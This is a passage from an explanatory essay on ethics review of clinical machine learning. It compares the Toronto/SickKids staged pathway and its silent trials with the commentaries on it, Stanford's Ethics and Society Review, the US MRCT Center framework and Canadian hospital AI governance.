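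For PREDICT, Yan and colleagues compare their models' results by sex, age group, language, neighbourhood income and several measures of deprivation. They can't do the same for race or ethnicity because the hospital's electronic records do not contain them. They also write that a model often cannot meet every definition of fairness at once, so they rely on a "clinical champion", a clinician who backs the project and commits time to it, to help set each project's goals. The champion knows the patients well but also has a reason to want the model to go ahead, which is a good argument for having the REB approve the fairness plan beforehand.

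In PREDICT, the clinical team also chooses the cut-off for alerts and decides whether the silent results are good enough for the model to enter care. Yan and colleagues illustrate the choice of cut-off with a hypothetical model tested over ten months on 930 cases, 205 of which had the outcome. One cut-off produces 72 alerts, just over half of them correct, but misses 166 of the 205. Another misses only 51 but produces 494 alerts. If the alert triggers a visit from a scarce specialist, staff may have to accept the first cut-off. The choice depends partly on staffing, which an ethics board is poorly placed to judge, but it also determines how many patients the model will miss.

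The hospital's Adoption of AI Systems Policy requires the AI service's assessment even for projects that don't go to a research ethics board because they count as quality improvement. SickKids said at the launch that the service also monitors and improves systems, work that continues after a trial would have ended. PREDICT already does some of this for its own models, checking nightly for changes in the incoming data and the predictions.

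The public description of the policy does not specify whether every clinical model must go through a silent trial, or what evidence a purchased product needs. SickKids also has the same service help teams develop AI systems and assess them before use. This should help developers find problems early, but it also means that the service may assess a system it helped build.

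## Objections, replies and later uptake

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the framework in 2022 with short commentaries by other scholars. Levi and colleagues at Stanford found "a lot to applaud", particularly in the silent trial and the clinical evaluation. Other commentators worried about bias. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *Ethics Core Members Pen Guest Editorial for AJOB Focus on Machine Learning* (2022) quotes the complaint that current ethics rules and regulation do not adequately protect "communities at higher risk" of bias.

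In May 2022, three of the framework's seven authors replied to the commentaries in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (Anderson, McCradden and Stephenson, 2022), which discussed social harms, big tech and institutional accountability. Goldenberg did not sign the reply, so it is not evidence of her views. The pathway's design and later use also help show which objections are sound.

### Harm beyond the study's participants

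The most far-reaching objection from Levi and colleagues is that review boards protect the people in a study but not society. US federal rules tell a board weighing a study's risks to leave out the "possible long-range effects" of putting its findings to use. As a result, many boards decline to review AI research that doesn't directly involve human subjects, even if the finished tool could harm many people.

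Levi and colleagues give three medical examples. A model that learns treatment choices from past records may also learn the prejudices in them. Insurers could get hold of a model that predicts who will fall ill and use it to refuse cover. A hospital under financial pressure could replace its specialists with software that was meant to assist them.

The Toronto pathway can catch part of the first problem, because a silent trial shows whether a model makes more errors for one group than another. But it can miss prejudice in the outcome used to judge the model, which for the SickKids kidney model was the surgeons' decision to operate. If surgeons had operated too rarely on children from some group, the model would have learned to predict surgery too rarely for them, and the silent trial would have counted those predictions as correct. The objection still holds for the insurer and the redundant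 specialists, because both are outside any clinical trial.

The federal rule has some merit, since a hospital's board has no special skill in forecasting insurance or labour markets and could block useful research on a guess. The rule is also American, while the framework comes from a Canadian hospital. But *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* cites work from Britain and Canada suggesting that health researchers there who use AI also tend to treat ethical issues and social impact as separate matters.

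Levi and colleagues propose an additional review for social harm. Under Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, a large AI institute at the university releases grant money only after researchers have dealt with their project's risks to society. Applicants send a short statement with their proposal, describing the most serious risks, the principles they will follow to reduce them and how the study's design applies those principles. The institute first judges the proposals on merit, and a panel then reads the statements for those the institute wants to fund. One recent panel had members from nine fields, including computer science, medicine, history and anthropology.

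The panel aims to reduce harm, since eliminating it is often impossible. Its members may point out a risk the applicants missed or suggest a collaborator, and the exchange can go several rounds before the panel sends a recommendation to the institute. Levi and colleagues give the example of a system meant to keep students from dropping out. It might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep, so the researchers bring in an expert on inclusive education and test whether the system works across groups.

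Tying the review to funding lets a funder reach every applicant before they have settled on their data and methods. Voluntary checklists tend to attract only researchers who already care, and conferences that require an ethics statement receive it when the work is finished.

The Stanford review applies only to people who need its funding, which leaves out most companies and any hospital that pays for its own model. The panel also judges plans, and no plan would have revealed that the kidney model failed on a different image format. The review therefore works better as an addition to the Toronto pathway than as a substitute, and Levi and colleagues present it as only one possible approach.

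### Private developers and stored records

Levi and colleagues doubt that the existing system will adapt as easily as the framework implies, because companies do most of the development and the rules do not require them to seek review. They also ask why companies and universities would accept the proposal, and what obstacles it might face.

A hospital does have strong leverage, because companies need its agreement to run their products on its patients. It can insist on a silent trial first, whoever built the model. SickKids already requires an assessment of the systems it buys. But this leverage comes too late for the first stage, because by the time a product is on sale, the company has already chosen the records, the patients and the outcome to predict, and the buyer may never learn how.

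*Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), the World Health Organization's guidance on ethics review, still lists among the challenges for ethics committees that private companies might not submit such research to them.

A related complaint was that the framework's first stage relies on data governance that was not yet standard practice. This also looks sound four years later. In September 2026 Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators adopted a joint resolution, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research*. They warn that an AI system can identify people by combining de-identified records with other information, that developers may train systems on illegally obtained data, and that outputs may be sold without authority, and they say the health sector "must act now". A hospital that treats de-identified records as harmless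 may therefore be underestimating the main risk of the first stage.

### Fairness, and boards with fewer resources

Several commentaries dealt with fairness, including one by Ferryman and one by Martinez-Martin and Cho, who asked whether evidence-based medicine can address it. The answer depends partly on whether the model's performance has to be fair, or patients' health, or both. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, aim for both. A model might detect disease equally well in two neighbourhoods, for example, while families in one cannot get to the clinic for treatment. A silent trial can measure only performance, because the effect on health appears in the third stage, once clinicians act on the outputs.

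A trial large enough to measure the average effect may still be too small to show harm to a minority. The team also needs records of who belongs to which group, and SickKids lacks these for race. Evidence-based medicine can therefore test for unfairness only if someone plans the comparison and collects the data for it.

Other commentators looked beyond the single hospital. Char wrote about local ethics review in a global market for medical AI. Ho and Malpani discussed a global approach, as did Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues. Local review is difficult in practice because a company can sell one product in dozens of countries, and under the Toronto model each hospital's board would have to judge it with whatever expertise the board has.

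Some ethics boards have little capacity to assess algorithms. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, an interview study of health research ethics committees in Tanzania, quotes the head of one committee's secretariat: "evaluating algorithmic fairness or bias is beyond our capacity". The office could check that the forms were complete. At SickKids, by contrast, bioethicists and computer scientists designed the pathway together. A hospital without such expertise could adopt the same three stages and get much weaker protection from them.

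WHO warns of a related danger, "ethics dumping", in which researchers go to a place with weaker oversight to do work that their own country would not allow. It also lists poor coordination between committees as a problem for research that spans several countries.

Central review could help, but it could not replace local testing, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another. A well-staffed central committee could examine the training data and the fairness analysis once, and each hospital could run its own silent trial. This would leave boards like the Tanzanian ones with fewer technical questions to answer alone.

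### Oversight of the whole system

Vayena and Blasimme's commentary called for a systemic approach to oversight. The argument for this approach is that many decisions that determine whether a model is safe fall outside a research protocol. Managers decide how many staff will answer the alerts, suppliers change the software, and a funder may have chosen the problem the model addresses. A research ethics board has no authority over most of these people.

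The framework's lead author has since moved some way in this direction. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, by McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, treats medical AI as part of a system that includes people and their working practices as well as software. In the SickKids vomiting study, for example, any benefit will come from the model and the treatment pathway together. Anderson, who signed the 2022 reply, is a co-author of the paper.

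Vayena went on to co-chair the expert group behind the WHO guidance, which is closer to her 2022 position than to McCradden's. One of its headings is about why the operating model of research ethics committees is "not fit for purpose", and a chapter covers what other groups could do, such as funders, journals, regulators and the committees that control access to data. The guidance also lists considerations for ethics committees, so WHO still sees a role for them.

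One of WHO's criticisms is that committees examine research too early, while Levi and colleagues want ethical questions raised sooner. A project can need both early and later review, because researchers can easily change the choice of data at the start, but nobody knows how the model performs on current patients until much later. The Toronto pathway handles this better than a single application does, because the board sees the project again before the silent trial and before clinicians receive any outputs.

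### CANAIRI and the spread of silent trials

The silent trial has attracted more organised support than the rest of the framework. CANAIRI, an international collaboration that promotes local silent trials, set out its aims in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper that Goldenberg co-authored. The case for silent trials does not depend on the argument that clinical machine learning is research, because a hospital that regards its model as quality improvement has just as much reason to find out whether the model works on its own patients.

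CANAIRI's scoping review, published in *Nature Health* in February 2026, included 75 of the 891 articles considered. Most of these studies reported technical scores in detail but included little about the people who would use the model or be affected by it. The omission is partly excusable because clinicians do not see the predictions in a silent trial and so have no reactions to report, but researchers can still ask whether the predictions would arrive in time to be useful, who would respond to them and what patients think. The SickKids kidney team was unusual in surveying families during its silent trial.

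The gap matters because much of the risk in the next stage comes from what staff do with an output, as the Yale kidney-alert trial suggests. A team that has measured only accuracy can tell its ethics board very little about that risk.

The 75 studies also do not show that hospitals are following the Toronto framework. *Do no harm* recommended silent testing in 2019, and a team could run such a trial for purely technical reasons. The journal's page for McCradden and colleagues has recorded 24 citations and almost 21,000 views, which suggests far more people have read the paper than have built on it in published work.

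Most developers never reach a silent trial. In *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that the literature contains tens of thousands of clinical machine learning studies, but relatively few models have entered routine use. They argue that many projects ended with testing on stored records, even when the stated goal was to improve care, and so they reject the usual description of this gap as a delay. In the framework's terms, those teams finished the first stage and had no plan for the second.

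### A different set of stages for American boards

American review boards now have their own three-stage scheme, the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025). The MRCT Center, a clinical trials centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, developed it through a task force run jointly with WCG, a company that operates review boards. The task force included staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and two drug companies. The stages are discovery, translation and deployment, which the task force compares to the phases of a drug trial.

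| Toronto stage | Nearest US stage | What US boards should check | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory data access | Discovery | Where the data came from, consent or a waiver, the risk of re-identification | Very similar |
| Silent trial | Translation | Intended use, error rates, plans for dealing with bias | No requirement to use current patients or hide the outputs |
| Prospective clinical evaluation | Deployment | Human oversight, medical device rules, changes to the model | Also covers AI used within a trial of something else, such as a drug |

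The most important difference is in the middle stage. MRCT Center describes deployment as using a "tested and validated" system but does not specify a silent trial as part of validation. A board could therefore accept good results on stored records and let the model go straight to patients. The faulty first version of the SickKids kidney model would have passed such a test. An American board could still ask for a silent trial, since under the guide it must consider whether validation has been adequate, but it would have to think of the idea itself.

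The American guide also does not use equipoise, the Toronto framework's main justification for giving an alert to some patients and withholding it from others. It directs boards only to weigh expected benefits against risks.

MRCT Center goes further on other points, telling boards to find out whether a model is "locked" or keeps learning during the study, and to agree in advance which changes would require a new review or a return to an earlier version. It also asks whether researchers should seek consent even when a study qualifies for a waiver, and what a reasonable person would want to know. A board might find the consent question awkward for a study like the SickKids kidney team's silent trial, which went ahead without written consent from parents.

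Participants should also understand that their data may stay in a model after they withdraw. The guide warns that data, once incorporated into an algorithm, "cannot be removed". The decision to take part is therefore harder to reverse than in a study that only keeps their data on file.

Two of the older objections also apply to this guide. First, its stated purpose is to protect participants, so it still does not cover insurance or jobs, although boards should ask whether a model will affect under-represented groups differently. Second, it leaves out most quality improvement. A project may count as research if the team intends to apply the lessons more widely, but a hospital with purely local aims can still avoid the whole procedure.

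The two schemes are similar, but one need not have come from the other. MRCT Center credits its stages to a 2024 white paper by Eto, Lifson and Vidal; Eto and Lifson served on the task force. Its reference list omits the 2022 framework but includes a 2020 commentary by McCradden, Anderson and Zlotnik Shaul on research ethics oversight of machine learning, so the task force evidently knew some of the Toronto group's work. Drug trials are a more obvious model for the stages and were available to both teams.

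### Hospital governance in Canada

In October 2026 T-CAIREM, the University of Toronto's centre for AI in medicine, released Toronto's latest guidance, a governance framework for hospital managers. All 15 members of the city's academic hospital network, including SickKids, gave input. The framework covers an AI system from first evaluation and purchase through monitoring to retirement, including the years after adoption that the 2022 pathway leaves out.

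It also covers generative AI, which produces text or images. T-CAIREM notes that a hospital might approve a system for drafting clinical notes and then need a different assessment before using it to recommend treatment. This poses a problem for any staged pathway. The kidney model could do only one thing, so a silent trial could test it for that purpose. With a general-purpose system, staff can start a new and riskier use without installing anything, and earlier test results may be of little help in judging it.

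Canadian hospitals still lack a common way to compare results. Digital Health Canada (2026), an association for people who work in health technology, reported in January that definitions and measures were inconsistent and that provinces learned little from one another. It is developing a national toolkit for evaluating clinical AI, including a "minimum viable evaluation pathway".
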